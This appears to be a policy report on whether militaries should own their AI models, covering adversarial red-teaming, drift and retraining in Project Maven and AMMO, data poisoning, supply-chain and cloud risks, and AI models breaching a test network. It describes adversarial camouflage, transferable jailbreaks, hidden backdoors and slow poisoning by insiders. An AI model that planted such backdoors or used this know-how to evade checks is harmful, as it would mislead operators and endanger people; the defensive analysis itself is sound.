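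SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. In AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The plan was to run four exercises over nine months on self-driving ground vehicles, then repeat the process with drones.

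The plan also addresses two weaknesses of laboratory tests. DARPA intends to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems to measure how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The ground vehicles have laser scanners as well as colour cameras, and the drones have thermal cameras, so a pattern that fools only a colour camera may not be enough.

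DARPA has since hired companies to develop the attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 for work on physical deception, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

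### Red-teaming for the Air Force

The National Academies advised the Air Force to use red-teaming to study two situations. In one, the enemy relies on camouflage and concealment without ever breaking into a network. In the other, the enemy first tries to break into a network and then attacks the AI. The Air Force could use the findings to train its models against those attacks, and its testers could then check whether the training worked.

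The committee found that defences trained on known attacks do not work against novel ones, so this cycle protects a model only against attacks the red team thought of. It also warned that too much adversarial training might let an enemy with limited access to the model work out which attacks the Air Force had prepared for. And it found that little was known about how such attacks affect people working with AI. For example, an analyst might notice a tank that the model missed, or might stop looking because the model had found nothing.

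By 2024 the Army had begun to build tools for such tests, including one called PROTECT that Bastian described to AFCEA. It runs simulated attacks on a model and its data, then gives the user a report on the weaknesses. But the Army office that normally does red-teaming had never tried to attack AI, and Bastian estimated that the necessary skills and tools could take another couple of years to develop.

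### What ownership adds

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, so if the Army only rents a model, the vendor would have to do the training. The vendor would need realistic pictures from the Army's drones and information about the enemy's camouflage, some of which the Army may want to keep secret. In its own controlled environment, the Army can use captured equipment and classified reports to decide which patterns to train against. It can also retrain the model soon after encountering a new pattern.

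Access to the weights also makes testing more thorough. A tester who has them can calculate which changes to a picture would do the most damage, rather than submitting pictures and finding weaknesses by trial and error. This gives a better idea of what a well-informed enemy could do. Licensed or open weights are enough for this kind of testing.

Keeping the weights secret makes the enemy's task harder. The National Academies' committee thought attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. Reifschneider tested three kinds of attacker. One had the boat detector's weights, another had only a related model of a different size, and the last had a model of a different design. The attackers' patterns hid boats less often as access to the detector decreased.

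Secrecy gives only partial protection, however, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. *TACO* (2024) describes a camouflage pattern for trucks designed to fool one detector. In computer-generated images, it also worked against detectors with other designs, probably because the detectors share weaknesses. The National Academies' committee acknowledged that attacks can transfer in this way. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on a model it can download and then use it against a secret one. Language models have the same problem. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes hostile prompts that researchers found using small open-weight models and that also worked on leading commercial systems.

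The Army's plan to build on other developers' models could weaken the secrecy further. If the base model were public, an enemy could practise on it and would lack only the effects of the Army's additional training. A model on a drone is also hard to keep secret for long because, as Bastian pointed out, an enemy who shoots the drone down can try to reverse-engineer it. The committee suggested that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that it would hold back until a war so that the enemy could not study them. Only an organisation that controls its own models could easily do this, and even a reserve model might share weaknesses with public ones.

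Some of the most promising defences don't depend on the model's weights. To detect disguised boats, Reifschneider compared the vessel type reported by the camera with the vessel's movement. The system raised an alarm if the camera identified a pleasure boat but radar showed it closing on the port faster than pleasure boats normally do. In simulations of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, this check caught 94% to 95% of boats disguised as recreational craft, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone. Using both checks together produced false alarms on 4.9% of harmless vessels and 12.3% of recreational ones.

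An attacker could evade both checks by approaching slowly, but would need at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles without triggering the alarm for closing speed. The simulations used recorded ship-tracking data in place of radar, so a real system might do worse. The method requires only the camera model's output and an independent radar track, so it would work just as well for a military that rents its model from a vendor as for one that trained its own.

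## Why do military models need retraining, and who should do it?

Models drift because the scenes they have to interpret keep changing, while their weights stay the same until someone changes them. New terrain is one cause. For example, Defense One reported Patel's warning about taking a European model to the Pacific.

A model can also lose accuracy while being used in the same place. A new camera might record the scene with different colours or less detail, snow might cover the ground, or the enemy might hang nets on its tanks. Snow is more predictable than camouflage because seasons repeat, so a model trained on several years of footage can learn to cope with it. But an enemy can keep changing its camouflage in response to what the Army's models have learned to recognise.

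### Project Maven in new terrain

The best public record of drift in military models comes from Project Maven, which the Department of Defense launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts Maven's accuracy at about 80% a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. But more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project.

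Both figures could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. If a model reports 200 tanks in an area that contains 100, and 80 of those reports are right, it has found 80% of the tanks, but 60% of its reports are wrong.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also struggled in Ukraine in early 2022. Manson told The Wire China that they couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. Their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Maven team gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models, after which the scores began to recover.

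Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow. If those figures were recent, two years of retraining had not fixed Maven's poor accuracy in snow.

No newer overall score appears to be public, and later reports are mixed. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. In 2023 the department began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships. Its software has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the top US general, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking.

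Many of these figures describe models that are several years old. Current base models may need fewer new pictures to adapt to a new place, but none of these accounts includes measurements of that.

### One retraining cycle

If snowfall makes the Army's drone model worse at detecting vehicles, the Army first has to notice the decline. Analysts will soon see false detections, such as a snow-covered shed labelled as a tank. They are less likely to see the tanks the model missed, because nothing draws their attention to those frames.

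To measure how many vehicles the model misses, analysts have to search some randomly chosen frames themselves and compare their results with the model's. A sample of 100 different vehicles would reliably reveal a fall in the share found from 80% to 60%, but detecting a fall to 77% would take well over 1,000. Snow can arrive overnight, so the rule of thumb that abrupt changes suggest poisoning would mislead the Army here.

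Next, the Army collects and labels snowy footage. Training one Maven model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If each took 30 seconds to label, ten people could finish in about a working day, so finding suitable images may be harder than labelling them. When Maven's developers wanted data for hunting submarines, they found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its patrol aircraft after every mission.

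Good labelling also takes committed staff. Maven began with volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The project later had a team of 400 labellers, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager...*, a 2023 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Once the new images have passed the checks for poisoning, engineers usually continue training from the current weights. They mix the snowy images with older ones, because further training on snow alone may make the model worse at recognising tanks in summer.

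Testers then try the new model on snowy scenes it has never seen, and on older cases to check that it hasn't lost any ability. They have to choose the snowy scenes carefully. CSIS describes a model that University of Washington researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in the training pictures had snow behind them, so the model learned to look for snow. The Army's model might learn to report any large shape in snow as a tank if most of its snowy footage came from one column of tanks. The test set should therefore include snowy pictures of school buses, lorries and empty fields.

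Approval can take longer than all the technical work. In 2023 CSIS reported that new or updated software routinely waited 6 to 18 months for permission to run on government networks. Under a "continuous" authorisation, officials approve the method of making and testing updates in advance, which avoids most later waits. Organisations using Platform One, an Air Force software service, said they could release updates more than ten times a day. But an automated security scan won't detect that a new model misses tanks in shadow, so the approved tests also have to measure accuracy.

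Finally, the Army releases the new weights, ideally to a few drones at first. It can run the old and new models on the same video and investigate where their outputs differ. It also keeps the old weights so that it can return to them, or roll back, if the new model fails. A rollback is fast only if the drone still carries the old weights or has a good enough link to receive them. Rolling back also brings back the old model's trouble with snow, and it won't remove a backdoor that entered during an earlier cycle.

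### Project AMMO

The most detailed public timings come from Project AMMO, which updates the models that Navy underwater drones use to find mines. The Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office that brings commercial technology into the military. The models have to distinguish mines from harmless objects, such as fish traps, in sonar data. A 2024 Bloomberg report republished by gCaptain explains that a sandy seabed poses a different problem from a rocky one, so the models need retraining for each new area.

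Before AMMO, the Navy tied software updates to the drones' maintenance schedule, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a post by Domino, which supplies the project's main platform. The Navy can now send a new model remotely when a drone surfaces. DIU officials told Bloomberg that this had cut the time to deploy a model from six months to less than a week. Sailors still review the images, but missions need ten fewer sailors and take two days less.

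Other accounts give somewhat different times:

| Account | Time before AMMO | Time with AMMO |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, on an exercise in autumn 2023 | Six months to update a model | A few days, a 97% cut |
| A company release in Defense and Munitions | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Two weeks for each |
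| A DIU official quoted by Military Embedded Systems | Six months to improve the software | One to two weeks, then six days in an exercise with Australia |
| Domino, August 2026 | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | Six days for each |

Latent AI, another company on the project, advertises an 18-fold cut, which would reduce six months to about ten days. Some of the variation probably reflects improvement over time. None of these accounts makes clear whether the time is counted from when the Navy notices a problem or only from when it has collected and labelled new sonar data. If the latter, the full cycle could be much longer than six days.

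The accounts also omit how many mines the updated models found or missed. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded a naval task force involved in the project, said in a statement published by Latent AI that the Navy had updated its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance", but he gave no figures. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a case study by Fiddler AI, which supplied monitoring tools, describes monitoring deployed models as one of the Navy's difficulties before AMMO.

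The Navy has kept expanding the project. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reported one award, and a contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, during a ceasefire in the war with Iran. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026), an executive at Domino, which sells the service, gave the hypothetical example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

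The approach is also spreading beyond mines, which stay put, to submarines, whose crews try to avoid detection. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated a sonar system that can be retrained quickly during a large Pacific exercise that year.

### Fine-tuning in the field

Under Next Generation Command and Control, the Army wants to do some retraining on or near the battlefield. Joe Welch told Heininger that the aim was for developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge". Soldiers would see the first snow before anyone at headquarters, and they could use their footage without sending it home over a weak link.

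The obstacles to retraining are also greatest at the front line. Col. Anderson said that storage and computing hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". A unit might have a few hundred pictures of a new vehicle instead of 10,000, and have nobody free to label them a second time. If every division fine-tuned its own copy, the Army would also have to test and track many different models.

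One compromise would be to let soldiers train a small add-on that adjusts the model without changing its main weights. They could remove the add-on if it caused trouble, and a central team could later test it before sharing it with other units. Welch did not explain how much of a model soldiers would be allowed to change.

The network is unfinished. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army has a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no detailed schedule. After an exercise in early 2026, Army evaluators left tests of the data system under interrupted and degraded communications for later events. Fine-tuning on the spot would be most useful under those conditions.

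Ukraine has shown how quickly a small team can work when it is close to its users. A CSIS study describes two volunteer engineers who built a model in 2022 to help a Ukrainian army unit find camouflaged targets. They fielded it within weeks and kept improving it based on soldiers' feedback. The study attributes much of the US military's slower pace to its approval process and other bureaucratic constraints. It doesn't give the Ukrainian model's accuracy or the time each update took, so it is weak evidence of how well rapid retraining works.

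### Who should retrain the models?

If the Army retrains its own vehicle model, its footage stays inside the controlled environment and it doesn't have to wait for a vendor. Maven's history shows the risk of depending on vendors. After Google's contract ended in 2019, another company maintained its models until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, according to Kraus. Later, when the department tried to put ship-recognition models on drones, deliveries ran late. Some companies also insisted that their own models were good enough and that they didn't need to work with Maven, Manson said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

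But vendors can be fast. In the same interview, Manson described how officers supporting Ukraine in 2022 called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better models, and the companies retrained them overnight. Few armies have enough engineers to do that themselves. According to figures cited by CSIS, fewer than 2,000 people earned computer science doctorates in 2021, and fewer than 0.7% of them, or at most about 14 people, joined the government.

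AMMO combines the two approaches. Three contractor teams worked in a shared environment on Amazon's cloud service for government. It was approved for sensitive military data, with limits on what each team could see. Domino presents this setup as a way for the teams to work together without exposing data across contracts.

Who employs the engineers may therefore matter less than who holds the data, the test sets and the authority to release a model. An army that keeps all three can replace a slow contractor and check the next one's work. It still needs enough skilled staff of its own to recognise a bad update and, preferably, to retrain its most important models if a vendor leaves during a war.

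### More cycles give an attacker more chances

Each retraining cycle brings in new data, some of which an attacker may have supplied. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting poisoned data past the checks in any one cycle. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 4% with two cycles and about 65% with weekly cycles. The real increase might be smaller, because weekly batches could contain less data and be easier to inspect.

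An attacker could also spread poisoned labels across many batches. A hostile labeller who put five false labels into each weekly batch of 10,000 pictures would add 260 in a year. A second labeller who checked 500 pictures a week would miss all five in about three weeks out of four. Over the year, the checks would find about 13, but supervisors might dismiss each as an honest mistake unless they compared records across batches.

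Retraining quickly makes this worse because it leaves less time to investigate. An enemy can create the urgency by deploying new decoys that the model misidentifies, knowing that the Army will hurry to retrain on footage of them. The Navy's July 2026 AI strategy measures success by how quickly the service turns raw data into a military effect, according to Domino. Officers judged on that measure would have a reason to shorten the checks, because they would save time immediately and the damage might not show for months.

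Slow retraining is also a security risk, because it leaves a model exposed for longer after someone discovers poisoned data or a new enemy trick. The Army could manage both risks by giving a hurried update first to analysts who compare each detection with the video, and finishing the slower checks before the same weights guide a weapon. That would work only if the analysts actually made the comparison, and Kraus quotes an officer who described accepting Maven's conclusions in quick succession.

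## How secure is the government's own environment?

The hashes, audit records and trial training runs described so far protect a model only if nobody has tampered with the computers they depend on. Ownership gives the Army authority over those computers, but outsiders write much of their software and contractors help maintain them.

### Software from elsewhere

The Army's engineers would probably train their vehicle model with PyTorch, a free library that many AI developers use. PyTorch relies on other packages written by people the Army has never met. Each package usually runs with the same access as the training program, so a malicious one could copy the weights or change the data.

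In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public store for Python software, under the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed. For several days, people who installed that version on Linux received the attacker's package, which collected files and login keys from their computers and sent them out. The attacker did not have to break into their networks, because they installed the package themselves. PyTorch's standard version was unaffected.

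A larger attack followed in September 2025, when a self-copying program spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It stole developers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Engineers seldom train models in JavaScript, but they often use it to build the labelling tools and dashboards that support training.

The sites that host open-weight models can be targets too. One example is Hugging Face, where many developers get such models. OpenAI mentioned its exploitation in a statement about its own models' hacking abilities, but only to say that its then-unreleased Astra model had not been involved.

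Software from honest suppliers also has flaws, and AI now finds them quickly. According to Dudley (2026), a reporter at the news organisation ProPublica, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software in April 2026. Microsoft was struggling to fix them as fast as the model found them.

The Army can keep its own store of approved packages, record a hash for each version, and block installation from anywhere else. In its 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity, the Department of Defense recommends allowing only authorised software, restricting open-source code, and attaching a list of software components to each model's security file. An approved store would have blocked the fake PyTorch component, because a matching name would not have been enough to get it installed. The Army still has to decide when to admit new versions.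 If it waits a few weeks, other users may discover a malicious package first, but any flaws the new version fixes will stay unfixed until then.

### The cloud underneath

Part of the controlled environment may run on a company's computers. The Army planned a partly cloud-based system for Linchpin, and the Navy's contractors on Project AMMO worked in Amazon's government cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Department of Defense's cloud systems. Some of these systems held data that directly supports military operations and falls in the most sensitive category below classified.

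The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands into the government system. An engineer in China would take on a repair, meet an escort online and send the commands. One Microsoft contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges with staff in China each month.

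Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. But he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. ProPublica reported no attack by this route, but noted that it would be difficult to know whether one had happened.

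Department officials originally suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the cloud. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with them for Microsoft, said this would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. The following month, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", ProPublica reported. In September the department banned cloud providers from using staff in China. It also required companies to log every command and escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, according to ProPublica. Congress put a ban into law that December. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon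 IT Work* reports that the department did not respond to a question about the progress of the investigation and audit.

These changes did not end all foreign maintenance. Hegseth had written that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" have access, but the September rules allow escorted staff from "non-adversarial countries". ProPublica's July report left it unclear whether Amazon and Google also used escorts, as both companies declined to comment on the record.

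Someone who maintains the storage could alter a vehicle model file after it has passed every check. Hashes and signatures would expose the change, as long as the program that verifies them runs on a system this person cannot access. An army that uses a commercial cloud should therefore keep its signing keys and reference hashes outside that cloud.

### Insiders

An engineer who runs the training has the same access as a dishonest vendor, and can do far more damage than a labeller. Moving the training in house replaces a vendor's employees with the Army's own staff and contractors. The Army can vet these people more thoroughly, but must still trust some of them with broad access.

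Besides access limits and audit logs, the department's guide recommends that organisations screen staff, split sensitive duties between them, review their access when they change jobs, and plan for incidents caused by insiders. Access limits and divided duties can prevent some tampering, while logs mostly discourage it and help investigators afterwards.

Pressure to share data makes the environment harder to secure. Courtney quotes the defence secretary's January 2026 memo, which lets the department's Chief Digital and AI Office "direct release" of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Model developers need this access, but each release adds people who could leak the data or, if they can also write to the shared copy, poison it.

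### AI models as intruders

Attackers may soon need much less skill to get into a well-protected network. The UK AI Security Institute's post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The test network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators, and automated security software on the machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no company login details, and had to gain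 administrator control of the research division's Windows systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions made the attack easier. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding to intrusions. The testers had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. The network was small, and its software lacked the latest security updates.

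Active defenders might have stopped the models, but real defenders vary in how well they detect intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that CISA teams gained extensive control of two organisations' networks in authorised tests. Defenders at one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion, while those at the other noticed nothing.

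The institute also cautions that few organisations still run a network entirely on their own premises. A military training environment might, which makes the result more relevant to the Army. However, the models started with a connection to the network, which an attacker would first have to obtain.

At $168 a run, an attacker could afford to try to break into every contractor connected to the pipeline. The Army could also afford to run the same kind of test on its own network after every major change and fix the weaknesses the model finds.

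### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND researchers proposed a scale for how well an organisation protects a model's weights from theft. They defined each level by the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers |
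| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

RAND wrote the scale mainly for companies that develop the most advanced models, and warned that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years. No public assessment appears to place a government training environment on the scale, so the levels given here are informed guesses. A classified facility with guarded rooms, cleared staff and no internet connection is meant to resist foreign intelligence services, and might reach level 4. Microsoft's cloud under the escort system would have struggled to meet level 3, because the escorts could not reliably recognise a malicious command from an engineer.

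The training facility's rating is also a poor guide to the security of copies of the weights elsewhere. The Army could train its vehicle model at level 4 and then put the weights on a drone that an enemy can shoot down and take apart. The scale rates protection against theft, while the Army's main argument for a controlled environment is about tampering. A facility could keep its weights secret and still miss an employee's changes to the labels.

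### Isolation and two-person approval

Disconnecting the training computers from the internet, often called air-gapping, blocks the easiest remote attacks. It would also make it harder for malicious code to send out stolen data, as the fake PyTorch component did. But the pipeline can't be completely isolated if the Army wants to retrain its model often, because new footage, packages and security updates have to come in and finished weights have to go out.

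The Army can pass everything through a guarded transfer point, where staff scan each file and record who brought it. These checks delay updates, so an isolated network often runs older software with known flaws. Hardware that lets data flow in only one direction can keep an intruder from sending weights out through the channel that brings in footage, but it doesn't stop poisoned footage from coming in through that channel.

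The department's guide also lists dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a change before it takes effect. If one engineer in 200 worked for an enemy and the Army paired engineers at random, about one pair in 40,000 would consist of two hostile engineers. The protection is this strong only if each person can recognise a malicious change and has time to look for it. If the second engineer approves everything, the risk goes back to about one in 200. Digital escorts had this weakness because many could not judge the commands they were entering.

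### Repeating the training and signing the result

A second team can check whether anyone tampered with a training run by repeating it on separate computers. The first team records the exact data, code, settings and random numbers it used. If the second team gets weights with the same hash, it can be confident that nobody altered the first team's weights during training, unless someone made the same change in both places.

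Getting identical weights takes care because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Engineers can usually force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but they may also need the same type of processor and the same software versions.

Repeating a whole run doubles the computing. A check that takes less computing is to save the weights at 100 points during training and repeat 10 randomly chosen stretches between them. If an intruder tampered with one stretch, the second team would have a 10% chance of choosing it. If the intruder tampered with 20, the team would have about a 90% chance of choosing at least one. The team should also compare the last saved weights with the released ones, since someone might edit the weights after training ends.

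Repeating the training exactly also reproduces any poisoned data, malicious package or rigged random numbers. The second team could install its software from a separate source, and both teams could contribute to the random numbers so that neither controls them. This would make it much harder for a single dishonest engineer to plant an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described. None of this helps with a base model whose developer won't release the training data and code, because the Army can repeat only its own fine-tuning.

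Once the model has passed its tests, an authorised official can digitally sign the weights. The drone's software then loads only weights with a valid signature, which prevents an enemy from swapping the model as it travels over the network. The signature doesn't show that the model is any good, and a thief with the signing key could approve a malicious one. The Army could keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that two people must unlock together.

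Old models are another problem, because their signatures remain valid after someone finds a flaw in them. If the drone accepts any signed model, an enemy could try to reinstall an old one with a known weakness. The software can reject versions the Army has withdrawn, but the Army needs older models for rollbacks, so it must keep an up-to-date list of which versions are safe.

### One environment for every programme

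Few individual programmes could afford all these protections. A shared environment lets the Army pay for them once and concentrate its scarce security engineers there. The department's guide supports this approach through "inheritance", which lets a model rely on the protections of the computers and software that host it. The host systems need a full security authorisation, but the model needs only a narrower assessment. Officials can also reuse another office's test evidence.

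Approval to use a model in one setting does not necessarily cover another. Courtney notes that the Army has to assess a model separately for its office network and for disconnected equipment in the field. A programme can also inherit weaknesses from a shared training environment. For example, a flaw in the login system affects every model trained there.

Suppose 20 programmes each run their own environment, and each has a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. On average, one programme a year will suffer a break-in, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If they move to a shared environment with better security and a 2% annual chance of a break-in, the average falls to 0.4 programmes a year, but a single break-in could affect all 20.

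The shared environment is better on average in this example, but an enemy would have more reason to attack it. An intelligence service might spend years trying to get access to every targeting model the Army has, even if it would not spend that long getting into one vehicle programme. Losing 20 models in the first week of a war could also be far worse than losing them one at a time over 20 years.

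The Army could keep much of the saving by dividing the shared environment into compartments. Each programme would have its own data store, staff permissions and signing key, and would share only buildings, computers and monitoring. The Army could also keep trusted copies of its most important models and data offline, so that it could rebuild them after an attack.

### Who checks the owner?

When the Army builds its own model, the same organisation may set the schedule, train the model and decide whether it is secure enough to use, whereas the Army can at least insist on testing a company's model as an outsider. The department's guide leaves the security decision to an authorising official in the organisation concerned, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The official can approve a system with serious unresolved flaws by recording the reasons and a plan for dealing with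 the flaws, and can accept a system without security monitoring if the organisation documents an exception. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, though it encourages organisations to use it when they update those systems.

The most important independent check inside the department is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. Its 2024 manual on AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the office. The department argued that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

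In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that the department has "sharply curtailed" testing of major weapons and work on assessing harm to civilians. They think this makes it harder to be sure that weapons with AI will work as promised without excessive harm to civilians. They also question whether the department can get enough data from companies to test proprietary systems properly. Owning the pipeline would help with access to data, but the department would still need independent people with the time and skill to examine it.

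Hegseth has called the acquisition of new weapons "unacceptably slow". The January 2026 memo says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that do not come from law. Some of those requirements probably waste time, since programmes often repeat each other's tests. But the rule on independent test data comes from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive it too.

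Congress has put some checks outside the board's control. Section 1533 of the annual defence law requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models across the services, with common standards for performance, testing and security. Common standards would make it harder for a hurried office to choose an easier test for its own model. But the team also answers to the defence secretary, so Congress would need its own access to the results to know whether the department was applying the standards strictly.

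## What does a military give up by building its own models?

A military that builds its own model has to pay for computers and staff, and may still end up with a worse model than it could have bought. How much worse depends on what the model is for. A small team can build a good narrow model, which does one job, such as finding vehicles in drone video, and companies may have nothing better to sell. A general language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, drafts documents, writes code and answers questions on almost any subject. Training a leading one takes so much money and expertise that the US Army and Air Force have so far relied on companies to do it.

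### Building a vehicle detector

A vehicle detector needs footage of the right vehicles, and an army with drones usually has more of it than any company. Ten people could label enough pictures for a Project Maven model in about a day. Training doesn't need much computing either. Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on 1.28 million pictures in 5.3 hours. A detector for large aerial images would take longer, but a few servers should be enough.

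Most of the cost is therefore staff. Suppose an army employs eight people to collect footage, check labels, and train and test one model. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $2 million a year. The proposals the Army rejected for targeting software across its XM-30 combat vehicle fleet came to more than $500 million a year. A supplier would have to do more than the in-house team for that money, since it would also build the software around the model and support it in the field. But the Army could hire a much larger team and still spend far less.

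It would also have to give the team access to usable data, software and computing power. Perkins (2020), in *Trust Algorithms?*, described how the Army held back its own AI engineers. The engineers often spent hours finding out who could give them access to a dataset. One data owner didn't trust an engineer to download the data and sent a laptop with programs already installed. Some government computers blocked standard AI software, and a few offices held most of the computing power. Even the available data could be hard to use. For example, video from Reaper drones had position readings burned into the picture, which interfered with object detectors.

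Perkins, an Army Reserve major, thought a widely used open-source library was unlikely to be a threat. The fake PyTorch component that appeared two years later suggests that Perkins underestimated the risk. But Perkins also proposed a store of vetted packages that engineers could install freely, which would have spared them most of the waiting.

An army that builds its own narrow model mainly gives up a vendor's experience and continuity. A company may have trained detectors for many customers, while a military team can lose its best engineer to a new posting. But the army knows which mistakes matter most and can test for them with footage no vendor has seen.

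### The cost of a leading language model

Language models take far more computing. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Larger models also need more text to make good use of their weights, so developers tend to increase both. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, takes about a hundred times as much computing.

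The table shows this rule applied to three jobs, assuming a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Both are round figures for hardware a few years old.

| Job | Weights | Tokens | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 70 billion | 30 million | 9 | Less than $20 |
| Training a small model from scratch | 13 billion | 260 billion | 14,000 | $28,000 |
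| Training a very large model from scratch | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 83 million | $170 million |

The small model is the same size as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained for their poisoning experiments. An army could easily afford to train it, but few people would choose to use it today.

The $170 million covers one successful training run of the very large model. Many large models are cheaper to train because they use only some of their weights for each token. But the figure leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant, and the engineers' pay. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that if that growth continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion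 by 2027. Chips and staff were the biggest expenses.

The US Department of Defense could afford a billion-dollar training run. Its $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027 would cover about four, if it spent the money on nothing else. But access to companies' models costs much less. The department's four agreements with leading AI companies in July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total. Project Linchpin expected awards worth only $45 million by fiscal 2025.

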